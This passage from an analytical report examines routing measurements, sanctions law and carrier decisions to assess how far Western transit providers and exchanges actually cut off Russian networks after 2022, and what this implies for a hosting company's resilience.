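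Routers would treat the old and new arrangements identically, because Rostelecom announces its addresses under its own AS number, 12389, whichever company signs and pays for the contract. An outside observer who sees Cogent next to Rostelecom in a route can tell that the two networks are connected, but not which legal entity bought the link.

The two companies' statements did not rule out any of this. Lumen's ban on new sales covered companies based in Russia and services delivered there, so it would not have covered a Russian operator's foreign subsidiary that bought a connection in Frankfurt. Bajak and Ortutay report that Cogent likewise cut direct connections inside Russia but kept its links to Russian providers' subsidiaries at exchanges abroad.

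Their account of Cogent is hard to reconcile with the message on the NANOG list, according to which Cogent had no equipment in Russia. The most likely explanation is that Cogent reached some customers there over circuits rented from other carriers, as it does elsewhere for customers in buildings outside its own network.

A Russian operator that hands over traffic abroad also exposes its equipment there to local law. A router in Frankfurt, for example, is subject to German law. A German or Swedish court could act against equipment on its territory, as the American court did in the 3FN case. A court order could break links that Cogent and Lumen had chosen to leave in place.

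### Routes to Rostelecom before and after

ThousandEyes, a company that measures internet performance, compared the routes to Rostelecom on 8 February, before the invasion, and on 8 March, four days after Cogent's deadline. Using routing tables from 32 monitoring points around the world, it counted how often each network appeared immediately before Rostelecom in a route. The network in that position is the upstream that delivers the traffic to Rostelecom.

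Cogent's count rose by more than 140%, when it should have fallen to zero if Cogent had cut Rostelecom off. Lumen's count had been almost ten times Cogent's in February. It fell slightly, but Lumen was still the most frequent upstream in March. These changes left Lumen's count a little under four times Cogent's on 8 March, the day Lumen announced its disconnection.

The comparison is good evidence that both links existed on 8 March, because an upstream that had ended the service would not normally appear in the routes at all. The increase in Cogent's count does not show that Rostelecom was buying more from it. Monitors record only the routes in use, so the count could have risen because Rostelecom announced more of its address blocks through Cogent, or because networks had become less likely to choose routes through another upstream. The count also doesn't measure traffic, since a block with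 a million users counts the same as an almost empty one.

Test traffic from the day before is consistent with this. ThousandEyes found that Cogent exchanged packets with two Russian carriers, Rostelecom and Rascom, outside Russia. Cogent handed packets from Atlanta to Rostelecom in Frankfurt, and Rascom handed packets from St. Petersburg to Cogent in Copenhagen. Rascom and Cogent also exchanged traffic between Moscow and Atlanta in Copenhagen and Stockholm.

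Rostelecom also had alternatives. In the post that he first published on the day of Cogent's deadline, Madory listed the upstreams it could still use without Cogent:

| Upstream | Home country |
|---|---|
| Vodafone | United Kingdom |
| Telecom Italia Sparkle | Italy |
| Lumen | United States |
| Arelion | Sweden |

He gave these as examples, so Rostelecom may have had other upstreams. If both American carriers had dropped it completely, it would still have had a British, an Italian and a Swedish upstream. Companies in at least four countries would have had to withdraw voluntarily to isolate Rostelecom. Their home governments were coordinating sanctions, so the companies' decisions were not independent in the sense of the earlier model, but the carriers still did not all act together. Arelion, for example, kept serving Russian operators.

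The list gives no capacities. Madory warned that the loss of Cogent might cause congestion as the other carriers took over its traffic. Schaeffer expected that Russians might have trouble with video but would have plenty of bandwidth for smaller files.

### The London exchange

According to the Internet Society, LINX suspended two members, Rostelecom and MegaFon, on 11 March. The suspension took effect immediately and ended all LINX's services to them. In an email quoted by Data Center Dynamics, LINX's chairman, Pieter Knook, explained that the board had taken legal advice on British sanctions, which covered people named by the government and entities those people owned or ultimately controlled. The decision seems to have depended on who owned or controlled the two operators.

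This announcement is much easier to check than those of the two carriers, because Knook identified each network by its AS number and the service was membership of one exchange in one city. That narrow scope also limited its effect. MegaFon replied that its traffic through LINX had already fallen a great deal and that it had planned to leave in 2022 anyway. Nobody has confirmed this independently, and MegaFon had an obvious reason to say it after losing its membership.

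On the day LINX's board decided it could no longer serve Rostelecom, the largest foreign supplier of transit to Russia was still selling to Russian operators in Frankfurt and Stockholm, according to Madory. Lawyers in London may have read the sanctions more strictly than lawyers in the United States, or the rules themselves may have differed. Either way, a network in Rostelecom's position gained something from having suppliers under more than one legal system, even though the governments were allies.

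### Whether the links ever ended

The observations from March 2022 settle the fate of only two of these links, and one of those with a complication.

| Link | Last observation | Did it end? |
|---|---|---|
| Cogent–Transtelecom | Kentik saw it disappear at 17:05 UTC on 4 March | Yes |
| Cogent–VEON | Kentik saw it disappear at 17:05 UTC on 4 March | Yes, though Cogent said a week later that its decision did not cover VEON |
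| Cogent–Rostelecom | ThousandEyes found it in routes on 8 March | Unsettled |
| Cogent–MegaFon | Kentik saw it in use on 7 March | Unsettled |
| Lumen–Rostelecom | ThousandEyes found it to be the most frequent upstream on 8 March | Unsettled, with no sign that it did |
| Lumen–Transtelecom, MTS, MegaFon and VEON | Kentik listed them as customers on 7 March | Unsettled, with no sign that they did |

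On 7 March Madory assumed that Cogent would eventually disconnect Rostelecom, and he discussed the consequences, including those for countries such as Iran and Belarus that were partly connected through Russia. Four days later he told MLex that the disconnection no longer looked "very pending". Cogent's quarterly report doesn't show whether it disconnected Rostelecom, because the phrase "certain Russian customers" could either include or exclude it.

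Two more sources suggest that Lumen stayed. LACNIC's *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* compares links on 1 February and 19 March, and still lists Lumen alongside Arelion among the carriers with the most influence on Russian users' connections. Six weeks later, Lumen said that it served providers that sent traffic into Russia. Neither source proves that Lumen kept any particular contract, but both would be surprising if Lumen had dropped all five of its big Russian customers.

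### What an announcement can show

Cogent's and Lumen's statements are good evidence of what the two companies were willing to be seen doing. Bajak and Ortutay describe technology companies caught between public pressure to punish Russia and the fear of cutting Russians off from news that their government was suppressing. Cogent and Lumen could address both concerns by closing a small local business and keeping the links abroad. Neither needed to lie, since each could choose what it meant by "Russian customer" and "service in Russia".

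An announcement can also be evidence about future sales, but even here the wording matters, as the gap in Lumen's sales ban shows.

A carrier's announcement cannot by itself establish that a link has ended. An observer has to know which two networks the link joined, where they met and when service was due to stop, and then look for the link in routing data from before and after that time. LINX supplied all three details. Cogent gave its deadline to the minute but did not publicly list its customers, and Lumen did not name the customers it was dropping or those it was keeping.

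Routing data can also suggest a disconnection that did not happen. A link that has vanished from the tables may remain as an idle backup, and a customer that seems to have lost a carrier may be buying from it through a third party. Kentik's evidence on VEON and Transtelecom is convincing mainly because both operators lost Cogent as a carrier within minutes of a deadline Cogent had set in writing. Rostelecom had the same deadline, but its link to Cogent was still in use afterwards.

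## What routing measurements showed about Russia's connectivity after the withdrawals

Rostelecom never lost its link to Cogent. Seven months after Cogent's deadline, Madory (2022) reported in *Internet impacts due to the war in Ukraine* that Cogent had disconnected only a handful of Russian networks, that VEON had its connection back the following week, and that Lumen's announcement had "no practical effect". This settles most of the cases that were still open in March 2022. Because there was no general withdrawal, later measurements can show only how Russian networks coped with losing a few links.

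Research by Qrator Labs, a network security company, also suggests that Lumen stayed. The company ranks countries by how well they would survive a failure, using a model that removes one network at a time and counts how many of a country's networks would then have no path to a tier-1 carrier. APNIC's *The 2022 National Internet Segment Reliability Research* (2022), by Alexander Kozlov of Qrator Labs, names Lumen as the network whose failure would do Russia the most damage in IPv6. Some Russian networks may have reached Lumen through an intermediary, but Lumen probably could not have held that position in the autumn of 2022 if it had stopped carrying Russian routes in March.

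### Neighbors gained and lost

Emile Aben, a researcher at the European internet registry RIPE NCC, compared routing data from before and after the announcements. In the study, which LACNIC republished, Aben counted the Russian networks that appeared directly next to three tier-1 carriers on 1 February and 19 March 2022.

| Carrier | Russian neighbors gained | Russian neighbors lost | Net change |
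|---|---|---|---|
| Arelion | 6 | 13 | −7 |
| Lumen | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Cogent | 0 | 8 | −8 |

Arelion, which kept serving Russian operators, lost the most neighbors, while Lumen, which had said it was leaving, lost the fewest. Cogent stands out mainly because it gained no new ones. Networks change suppliers and peers all the time, so without figures for an ordinary seven weeks, it is impossible to tell how many of the 28 losses were related to the war.

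The most important networks that Cogent lost were Transtelecom and MTT, a Russian long-distance carrier. Aben does not list VEON with them, which fits Madory's report that Cogent had reconnected it by then. Aben also looked at the cities where Cogent and Rostelecom exchange traffic and found no evidence that any major meeting point had disappeared by 17 March.

The counts also don't distinguish transit from peering or measure traffic, and they may have been taken too early. Aben pointed out that transit contracts typically run for a year, so a carrier could leave quietly by not renewing. In May, though, Aben (2022) told a Dutch audience that RIPE NCC still hadn't seen much evidence of the sanctions that transit providers had announced.

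### MegaFon's port in London

The clearest before-and-after test concerns the London exchange LINX, which suspended MegaFon on 11 March. Aben used RIPE Atlas, a system of small devices that volunteers connect to their own networks to send scheduled test packets across the internet. One of its tests, the traceroute, lists the routers that a packet passes through.

Aben selected the pairs of sources and destinations whose traceroutes on 10 March always reached the destination and always entered MegaFon through its LINX port. The selected paths therefore all depended on the port that was about to close. Aben then followed the same pairs through the next day.

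At about 16:00 UTC on 11 March, the number of paths through the port fell sharply, but some remained, and Aben could not explain why. The displaced paths turned up at other members' ports at LINX and at the exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. About a quarter of all the paths still ran through MegaFon. VEON, Rostelecom, Transtelecom and RETN, which also provide transit in Russia, began to appear on the rest. The destinations remained about as reachable as before.

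All the destinations belonged to MegaFon, its customers or its customers' customers. Traffic to a network that buys transit only from MegaFon must eventually pass through MegaFon. Its competitors appeared on these paths, which suggests that many of the customers were multihomed, meaning they also bought transit from a competitor, and that routers switched to links that already existed.

This is good evidence about closing an exchange port but weak evidence about a transit cutoff, because MegaFon kept its transit contracts throughout. The traceroutes followed traffic only toward MegaFon, and they counted paths, so they could not show whether the new paths had enough capacity. Aben had also selected destinations that always responded, which may have favored well-connected ones.

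### Delay as a sign of congestion

A network can stay reachable while its connections become congested. Aben found a hint of this in the time packets took to reach Rostelecom and Transtelecom, which was nearly constant before the invasion but rose and fell once a day afterwards.

When a link has spare capacity, a packet's delay depends mostly on distance and is the same day and night. If evening traffic fills the link, packets queue at the router, so the delay rises during the busy hours and drops again overnight. Aben had seen the same pattern at the start of the COVID pandemic, but cautioned that here it could come from more traffic, less capacity or both.

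Transtelecom had lost its Cogent link but Rostelecom had not, so that loss can't explain both cases. Rostelecom may have taken on traffic that used to reach Russia another way. The daily pattern also appeared at Kazakhtelecom, the largest consumer provider in Kazakhstan, where users depend heavily on VEON and MegaFon. If the pattern does reflect congestion, the withdrawals also harmed users in Kazakhstan, which nobody was trying to punish.

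By contrast, *Internet Performance in the 2022 Conflict in Ukraine* (Mizrahi, 2022) combined RIPE Atlas, Google, Cloudflare and Speedtest data from the first two months of the war and found that internet performance had improved in Russia and become much worse in Ukraine. Both results can be right. A speed test, for example, usually runs to a nearby server and would miss a congested link in Frankfurt. *Two Months of War* (Kolkman, 2022) also found that web pages failed to load somewhat more often on Russian networks, possibly because of background congestion. Some international links probably did become congested, as Madory had predicted, but the effect was too small to show up in every national measure.

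### Five exchange points

While Aben followed one port, Trusin, Bertholdo and Santanna looked for damage across Russia's networks as a whole in *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (2022). They collected routing tables from the route servers of five large exchanges, listed every Russian network that had a route there on 19 February, and checked which were missing on 29 April.

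| Exchange | Russian networks on 19 February | Missing on 29 April | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3,749 | 117 | 3.1% |
| London | 2,886 | 109 | 3.7% |
| Amsterdam | 421 | 62 | 14.7% |
| Seattle | 419 | 61 | 14.5% |
| São Paulo | 415 | 78 | 18.7% |

Three exchanges that had routes to only about 420 Russian networks each raise the average of the five percentages to 10.9%. At the two that had routes to thousands, fewer than 4% went missing.

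Ukraine's average on the same measure was almost identical, at 11.1%, even though its networks were suffering bombing, blackouts and cyberattacks. Trusin and colleagues nevertheless describe considerable damage in Ukraine and very little in Russia. More Russian networks appeared than went missing during the same ten weeks, and the number of Russian address blocks also grew. The share of networks lost is therefore almost meaningless unless new networks are counted too. The researchers suggest that the missing networks might reflect changes inside Russia.

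A network missing from a route server may still be online through its transit providers. Conversely, LINX's tables still listed routes through Rostelecom and MegaFon after it suspended both. Other members supplied these routes, and LINX, which had only closed two ports, did not filter them out.

Trusin and colleagues found no fall in the number of Russian networks connected directly to LINX, although two had just been expelled. The most likely reason is that their data covers only open peering through route servers, while large operators often arrange peering separately with each network. They also had to leave out DE-CIX, the big Frankfurt exchange, because of gaps in its data. This omission matters because Frankfurt is one of the main places where Russian operators connect to Western carriers.

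Kolkman lists eight Russian networks that left exchanges between 28 February and 15 March, including the video service IVI, the content delivery company CDNvideo and Transneft Telecom. None of them is one of Russia's big national operators.

### Foreign providers and peers up to 2025

Testing Aben's suggestion that carriers might leave when their contracts expired required a longer series of measurements. In *How Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine Impacted the Internet Peering*, Chatzivasileiou, Kornilakis and colleagues (2024) took readings every three months from April 2021 to October 2023, using a public map of the internet. The map shows which networks are customers, providers or peers of others, as inferred from routing data.

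The number of foreign networks that provided transit to Russian ones stayed near 200 until April 2022, then fell steadily to 157 in October 2023. (Phokeer, in *How Isolated is the Russian Internet?*, gives the fall as 157 to 117, which misstates the paper.) Ukrainian networks account for about 35 of the 43 providers that Russia lost on balance. They made up 20% of the providers in April 2021 (about 40 networks) and 3.2% in October 2023 (about 5). Providers from all other countries declined only from about 160 to about 152. This suggests that the decline did not come from carriers letting their contracts run out, although the timing would fit that explanation.

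More providers came and went than these totals show. Chatzivasileiou and colleagues write that 119 foreign providers remained, apparently meaning that they were present at both the start and the end of the period. If so, about 80 left and 38 arrived. At least half of those that left must have been from countries other than Ukraine, and newcomers replaced most of those. The count also gives a tier-1 carrier the same weight as a small regional company, so it can't show whether Russia's capacity held up as well as its number of suppliers.

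The number of foreign peers fell much more, by 30%, from 3,333 in April 2021 to 2,329 in July 2022. Ukrainian networks account for only about 130 of the roughly 1,000 lost. Chatzivasileiou's article about the study, *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War on Peering Connectivity and Internet*, suggests that sanctions led foreign companies to end peering or move their services. That may be true of many, but the series starts ten months before the invasion, so part of the decline could have come before any sanctions. Routing data also misses most peering links, so a change in which networks supply the data can shift the count by hundreds. The number of foreign networks peering with Ukrainian ones more than doubled in a single quarter, from 680 to 1,500, and this data can't distinguish real growth from better visibility.

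When a network loses a peer, its traffic normally moves to a transit provider, so the fall in peers is evidence of higher costs and longer routes. It is also evidence that networks would have fewer backup connections if transit ended.

Chatzivasileiou and colleagues also found that 133 foreign networks left Russian exchange points and data centers between October 2021 and January 2022, 18 times the usual number for a quarter. The departures came before the invasion, so they can't have been a response to the carriers' announcements. Eighty-six of the networks were Ukrainian and only six were American. The researchers attribute the departures to bad relations between Russia and Ukraine and to preparations for a possible war. The dates are approximate because the databases behind them rely on networks and exchanges to report their own changes. One Ukrainian exchange was destroyed in March 2022,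 and the databases still listed it as active a year and a half later.

Chatzivasileiou presented an update in May 2025, with data up to January of that year. The number of Russian networks had fallen from 5,199 to 5,025 in almost four years, according to Chatzivasileiou's slides. More surprisingly, the number of foreign networks buying transit from Russian providers fell until October 2023 and then rose sharply, according to the transcript published by RIPE (2025). The number of foreign carriers supplying Russian providers had barely fallen.

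### Links to Asia

Carriers from countries that have not joined the sanctions could in principle replace Western ones. In October 2024 the Indian carrier Bharti Airtel appeared at MSK-IX, the main Moscow exchange, with a 100-gigabit-per-second port. Bhatia, in *Bharti Airtel starts peering in Russia*, found that Airtel was announcing about 23,000 of its roughly 26,000 address blocks there.

This gives Russian networks a direct path to India but not a new upstream. If Airtel were selling transit to a Russian network, it would pass that network's routes on to its own peers. Bhatia checked the routes that two of those peers had received from Airtel and found none from Russian networks. The check could have missed a very small or restricted transit sale.

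The link also seems to run through Europe. Test packets from inside Russia took at least 44 milliseconds to reach Airtel's address at the Moscow exchange and return, far too long for a router in the same city. Another Airtel router on the path was about 15 milliseconds from Düsseldorf. Bhatia concluded that Airtel probably has its equipment in London and rents a circuit from there to Moscow. An Indian company and a Russian exchange would then depend on a building under British jurisdiction, and counting carriers by nationality would not reveal that dependence.

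Chinese carriers are the other obvious candidates to replace the European carriers if they left. Routing data can show that a Chinese carrier connects to a Russian operator, but not how much traffic it could take over, which is what would matter in a cutoff.

### Restrictions that come from Moscow

By 2026 many Russians had much worse access to the foreign internet than before the war because their own government had restricted it. *The Slow Death of the Russian Internet* (Peterstam, 2026) describes how the authorities slowed YouTube until it was unusable in 2024, blocked more than 400 virtual private networks (which people use to get around censorship) by January 2026, and banned the messaging app Telegram nationwide on 10 April. In 2025 they also began shutting down mobile internet across Russia's heartland, mainly, they said, to hinder Ukrainian drones. Moscow and St. Petersburg had restricted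 mobile access for almost three weeks in early 2026. Since August 2025 the government has kept a "whitelist" of approved domestic services, which some observers expect to stay available during wider restrictions.

The pattern of an outage usually shows whether these measures or foreign carriers caused it, even though the two can look alike to users. Users in Moscow reported that the mobile restrictions varied in strength from street to street, which a carrier handing over traffic in Frankfurt could not cause. A ban on one app while other foreign services keep working also points to a filter inside the country, because a transit cutoff would affect all the traffic that had used the lost link.

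Foreigners can also mistake a blocked Russian site for a routing failure. In March 2022 ThousandEyes tested the website of a large Russian bank that most of the world couldn't open. The routes were in place and packets arrived normally, but the bank's own equipment refused connections from abroad, probably as a defense against attacks. Users in Russia could still open the site.

Routing tables alone would have been misleading in at least one case. Madory records that on 26 February 2022, a week before Cogent's deadline, Rostelecom stopped announcing the addresses of Russia's e-government platform outside the country. The platform hosted one of the sites that Ukraine had urged volunteer hackers to attack. Seen from abroad, its routes disappeared just as they would have if every foreign carrier had dropped it. We can tell that Rostelecom withdrew them only from the order of events and the platform's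 continued connection inside Russia.

Some departures fall in between. The German hosting company Hetzner ended its contracts with Russian clients in January 2024. According to Phokeer, it was one of several hosts that stopped operating in Russia after the country began requiring foreign hosting companies to follow strict rules, such as running a local subsidiary. Although Hetzner is a foreign company, it left in response to a Russian law, and it withdrew hosting rather than transit.

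### What kept Russia connected, and what a hosting company shares

Russia stayed connected mainly because most of its carriers stayed. The measurements show that it could lose several Cogent links and two ports in London and remain connected. It is still unknown how Russia would fare if Lumen, Arelion, Vodafone and Sparkle all left together, so the measurements don't prove that a large country can't be isolated, although they are sometimes cited as proof.

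Of Russia's advantages, a hosting company can most easily copy the number of carriers, by signing several transit contracts. Qrator Labs' *Resilience of national Internet segments in 2024* found that 41.2% of internet providers worldwide had a single IPv4 upstream. A host with five upstreams would be better connected than most, but all five would be judging the same customer on the same evidence. By contrast, foreign carriers had many separate Russian customers to consider, and Cogent dropped Transtelecom while keeping Rostelecom.

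To isolate Russia, carriers would have to drop or filter thousands of its 5,000 networks, many of which buy connectivity from one another. When MegaFon lost its London port, traffic for its customers could still arrive through its competitors. A single company cannot reproduce this redundancy, because a hosting company usually has only one AS number, or a few, and a carrier can block its routes with a short filter.

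Having many providers doesn't guarantee safety either, because they can come to depend on the same supplier. Ireland fell from 6th to 56th place in Qrator Labs' ranking in 2024 after several local operators made Arelion their only upstream. Providers can also concentrate their equipment in one place. In Russia, more than 440 providers had equipment in M9, a single Moscow building, by 2017, according to Qrator Labs. An accident there could do great damage, but foreign governments have no legal power over the building.

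Russia's exchange points (41 by Phokeer's count, 50 in the data used by Chatzivasileiou and colleagues) offer more limited protection. They let Russian networks reach each other without foreign carriers, so domestic services could keep working even if every link abroad failed. A host that joins an exchange may also keep its local visitors after losing all its transit, but this helps little if its users are in other countries.

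The last cause is commercial. Russian operators buy transit for over 140 million people and sell it to their neighbors. In *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025), Russia carried transit for 42.4% of the traceroutes in Kazakhstan, 72.6% in Tajikistan and 80.7% in Iran. Pak reports that Robbie Mitchell of the Internet Society has put Russia's share of Kazakhstan's actual traffic at 95%. A carrier that dropped Rostelecom would lose a large customer and disrupt service in countries that had done nothing to provoke it. This protection lasts only while Russian companies can pay foreign carriers, and Madory warned in March 2022 that financial sanctions might make that hard. A typical host is a small account that no country relies on, so a carrier loses almost nothing by dropping it.

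A host can get some of these advantages by buying transit from an operator that has them. If the host connects through Rostelecom, a foreign carrier that wants to stop serving it must either drop Rostelecom, which would affect everyone else who relies on that connection, or filter the host's routes specifically. However, the host has this protection only as long as Rostelecom is willing to keep it as a customer.

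## Which countries' carriers withdraw and which keep serving

In 2022 a carrier's home country was a poor guide to how it treated Russian customers. Of the two American carriers that announced they were leaving, Cogent dropped a handful of networks and Lumen carried on much as before. In Britain, LINX expelled two Russian operators, while the transit carrier RETN kept serving Russian providers and banks. Bellingcat's *Using Open Source Internet Routing Tools to Monitor a Sanctioned Russian Bank* describes a Norwegian company whose link to Sberbank disappeared on 2 March, nearly three weeks before Norway adopted its own sanctions. The company may have ended the link without waiting for the sanctions, though links between networks also end for ordinary reasons.

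Carriers from the same country could behave so differently because the law mostly left the decision to them. American and European sanctions exempt much of telecommunications, but neither exemption requires a carrier to keep a customer. Jurisdiction matters more when a government forbids a particular service, has power over the place where cables meet, or can withhold something the carrier needs.

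### Headquarters, contracts and cables

A carrier may have its headquarters in one country, sign a contract through a subsidiary in another, and connect its cables to the customer's in a third. Arelion has its headquarters in Solna, Sweden, and wholly owned subsidiaries around the world, according to its *Sustainability Report 2025*. Of the more than 76,000 kilometers of fiber its network uses between cities, only 10,000 are on its own infrastructure, and it gets the rest through long-term contracts. Most of its equipment is in other companies' buildings. Swedish law governs the people who run Arelion, but any router it keeps in Frankfurt is subject to German law, as the Russian operators' routers there are.

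The contract is the easiest of these to move, because a different company can sign it without anyone laying new cable. Russian operators were already buying bandwidth through European subsidiaries in 2022.

Cables are much harder to move, and they may cross a country that is otherwise uninvolved. About 60–70% of Russia's foreign traffic has passed through Finland since 2022, according to anonymous sources cited by the newspaper Kommersant and summarized in Meduza's *Finland to stop maintaining poles carrying communication lines with Russia, Kommersant reports* (2026). Up to 30% of the communication lines to Finland run along power lines, and the Finnish grid company Fingrid has told Russian operators that it will stop maintaining the poles in 2027. One source said that maintaining them for telecoms alone became unprofitable after Russia ended its electricity exports to Finland in 2022.

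One of the sources expected no effect on Russian subscribers, and the operators were already discussing other routes. Experts thought connections in northwestern Russia might get worse. Fingrid is not a carrier, but its decision could affect traffic bound for American, British and Swedish carriers, and a list of Russia's upstream carriers by nationality would not show this.

### How many governments cover the tier-1 carriers

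Bhatia's count of tier-1 carriers for August 2026 included companies from eight countries. The table groups the main carriers by headquarters and shows who sets the sanctions they must follow.

| Home country | Tier-1 carriers | Who decides on sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AT&T, GTT, Lumen, Verizon, Zayo (some lists add Cogent and Hurricane Electric) | United States |
| France | Orange | EU |
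| Germany | Deutsche Telekom | EU |
| Italy | Sparkle | EU |
| Spain | Telxius | EU |
| Sweden | Arelion | EU |
| Japan | NTT | Japan |
| India | Tata Communications | India |

Eight governments is a minimum, because lists of these carriers differ slightly. Many have included PCCW Global, which is based in Hong Kong, and including it would add a government that answers to Beijing. But the five European countries adopt economic sanctions together through the EU, so four decisions, in Washington, Brussels, Tokyo and New Delhi, could bind every carrier in the table. India is an obstacle in the Russian case because it has not joined the sanctions.

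How much one absent government matters depends on whether the other carriers only stop selling transit to Host, the invented hosting company, or also refuse its routes. Suppose that every carrier in the table except Tata stops selling Host transit. Tata takes Host as a customer and announces Host's routes to the others, which accept them like any other routes from Tata, and the whole internet can reach Host again. If the others also refuse Host's routes, Tata can connect Host only to Tata's own customers and to any smaller networks that peer with Tata.

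Host can also get around a transit cutoff by buying from a smaller carrier instead of a tier-1, since any carrier with working transit can resell it. RETN is one such carrier, and there are others in far more than eight countries. To stop this, the tier-1 carriers would have to press each of them to drop Host, or filter Host's routes themselves.

North Korea's internet provider depended on a Chinese carrier, China Unicom, until the Russian carrier Transtelecom became its second upstream in October 2017. Before then, a decision in Beijing or a fault at China Unicom could have isolated the country, but after that, carriers could choose to cut it off only if two companies under two governments both withdrew. One extra contract was enough partly because North Korea has only about a thousand public IPv4 addresses, so a single carrier could easily take all its traffic. A hosting company's traffic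 is closer in scale to North Korea's than to Russia's.

North Korea's two upstream carriers are less independent once their own providers are considered. Transtelecom, the Russian one, was a Lumen customer in March 2022, so traffic on that path could still have depended on an American carrier. Lumen had no contract with North Korea to end, but it could have refused to accept North Korea's routes from Transtelecom.

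### What the sanctions exempt

Cogent and Lumen made their announcements in early March 2022, before the American government had exempted telecommunications from its new sanctions. The exemption came on 7 April, according to Kelley Drye's *U.S. Issues Telecommunications & Internet Communications General License for Russia*, a law firm's notice. It took the form of a general license, a standing permission for transactions that the sanctions would otherwise forbid. The current text appears to be OFAC's *General License No. 25G*, from October 2024. (OFAC, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, runs sanctions for the US Treasury.)

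The license permits transactions "ordinarily incident and necessary" to sending or receiving telecommunications involving Russia. It also lets Americans, wherever they are, supply Russia with services for communicating over the internet, including web hosting and domain registration. The license therefore also covers an American carrier's foreign offices, such as one in Frankfurt.

The license excludes thirteen named organizations, including several state broadcasters and the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex. OFAC's *Are transactions related to telecommunications and certain internet-based communications* (2022) addresses whether the license extends to sanctioned people and companies. It describes what the license permits and lists the same thirteen exclusions, which implies that other sanctioned customers can qualify. Payment may still be a problem, because the license does not let American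 banks keep certain accounts for sanctioned Russian banks.

Another limit, more important to hosting companies, is that the license lifts only the prohibitions in the regulations on Russia's "harmful foreign activities". If the Treasury sanctioned a host under its separate program against cybercrime, a carrier could not rely on this license to keep serving it.

The Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2022/880* (2022) added an exemption in June to the EU's asset freeze, which normally forbids giving listed persons any funds or economic resources. The new article exempts funds and resources that are "strictly necessary" for EU telecommunications operators to provide electronic communication services in Russia, in Ukraine, within the EU or between them. It also covers data center services in the EU.

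Western governments wanted ordinary Russians to stay online. When Nokia announced in April 2022 that it was leaving Russia, it wrote that these governments had emphasized the continued flow of information and access to the internet (Nokia, 2022). *The Impact and Limits of Sanctions on Russia's Telecoms Industry* (Kolomychenko, 2024) suggests that the EU was much harsher on equipment, because it banned supplies of technology for civilian networks that the Russian state controls. Rostelecom and Transtelecom could therefore buy transit from European carriers but not routers from European manufacturers.

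### RETN and the sanctioned banks

An exemption meant for the public is hard to interpret when the customer is a bank. In 2024 Bellingcat and the Dutch outlet Investico examined more than a thousand companies and organizations connected to European internet providers, and found that five major Russian banks under EU sanctions appeared to have a business agreement with RETN.

Routing data doesn't show who pays whom, so the investigators inferred it using BGP Tools, a website that treats any network between a customer and the tier-1 carriers as a paid upstream. By that rule, Sberbank's main network had four paid upstreams: RETN and the Russian operators Vimpelcom, Transtelecom and MegaFon. Its link to RETN had been continuous since at least January 2022, and some of the addresses behind it seemed to belong to payment processing systems.

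Six lawyers told Investico that they had "no idea" whether the exemptions would apply to a sanctioned bank. A specialist in telecommunications law thought the answer might depend on whether the service was essential. The European text supports at least two readings. It exempts what is strictly necessary to provide the service, which could cover the cables and ports that any connection requires, whoever the customer is. But a prosecutor could argue that Sberbank doesn't need a fourth upstream from Britain because it already has three Russian ones. The article also refers to EU operators, so a British company might have to rely on an EU subsidiary or on British law.

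In May 2022 rights groups wrote to the British government with concerns about the effect of its new sanctions on internet access (ARTICLE 19, *UK sanctions and internet access in Russia and Belarus*, 2022).

Bellingcat contrasts Sberbank with Tattelecom, a provider in the Russian republic of Tatarstan that also connects through RETN. Tattelecom's customers can use that link to read foreign news, which the exemption is meant to allow. Sberbank's link probably makes the bank's business cheaper or more efficient. RETN could have dropped Sberbank and kept Tattelecom without harming the public.

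Dropping Sberbank would not have isolated it, since its three Russian upstream carriers would have remained. A tier-1 carrier could also have a path to Sberbank without having any Russian customers. Deutsche Telekom said in *DT ends its software development activities in Russia* that it had no business relationships with companies in Russia, yet Bellingcat found a path from its network to Sberbank through RETN. To close that path, Deutsche Telekom would have had to refuse the bank's routes or end its connection with RETN.

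### Arelion and American equipment

Arelion stopped new sales in Russia when the war began but kept 15 sites there where customers could connect. Because of those sites, it lost the right to buy network equipment from the United States, according to Inside Telecom's *Arelion rammet av sanksjoner fra USA* ("Arelion hit by sanctions from the USA"), which cites a note in the company's annual report. Arelion had not said whether it was considering leaving the Russian market.

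The United States has no general authority over a Swedish company's sales in Moscow, but it controls American exports. Kolomychenko explains that US export restrictions also cover products that other countries make with American technology. A global carrier needs a steady supply of new routers and optical equipment, so losing American suppliers could cost it far more than it earns from Russian customers.

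This pressure worked against the purpose of the telecommunications exemption. The Treasury's license permits hardware exports only if they also meet the Commerce Department's export rules. The United States could therefore approve of a carrier connecting Russians to the internet while denying it the equipment to do so.

Arelion seems to have regained access to at least some American equipment. Its 2025 report describes a trial on a 1,069-kilometer route between Stockholm and Hamburg using optical modules and routers from Cisco, an American manufacturer. The United States may have lifted the restriction or allowed particular purchases, or Cisco may have lent the equipment for the test. The trial doesn't show whether Arelion closed its 15 Russian sites, so it is unknown whether the pressure achieved anything.

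The case shows that a network using foreign carriers from several countries may still be exposed to one government's decisions. A Swedish and an American upstream carrier answer to different governments, but both may need equipment that one of those governments controls.

### Sanctioned networks keep their addresses

A network that has lost its carriers can sign up with a new one quickly only if it still has IP addresses to announce. RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates these addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, is a Dutch organization and must follow EU sanctions.

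RIPE NCC used to think that sanctions did not apply to internet addresses because addresses were not economic resources. CENTR, the association of European domain registries, reported that when RIPE NCC asked the Dutch foreign ministry in 2020, the ministry disagreed. Violating sanctions can bring up to five years in prison. The EU's 2022 exemption reopened the question. RIPE NCC's chief legal officer, Fragkouli, writes in *A Note on Our Latest Sanctions Transparency Report* that the Dutch authorities confirmed in April 2023 that the exemption covered internet addresses. The registry then lifted its restrictions on 49 organizations.

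When sanctions do apply, RIPE NCC freezes the registration of the holder's addresses. The holder can't acquire more addresses or transfer those it has, but it keeps its addresses and its membership, and can go on announcing the addresses through any carrier that will accept it. RIPE NCC's *Quarterly Sanctions Transparency Report (Q3 2026)* (2026) lists 41 restricted holders. RIPE NCC had confirmed that sanctions applied to 25 of them, and the other 16 had not cooperated or could not supply documents. Thirty-two of the 41 were Iranian. Only four were Russian, and those four held 1,024 IPv4 addresses in total.

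American sanctions also affect RIPE NCC's ability to bill some members and accept their payments. The registry has no duty to obey the sanctions, but Dutch banks take them into account.

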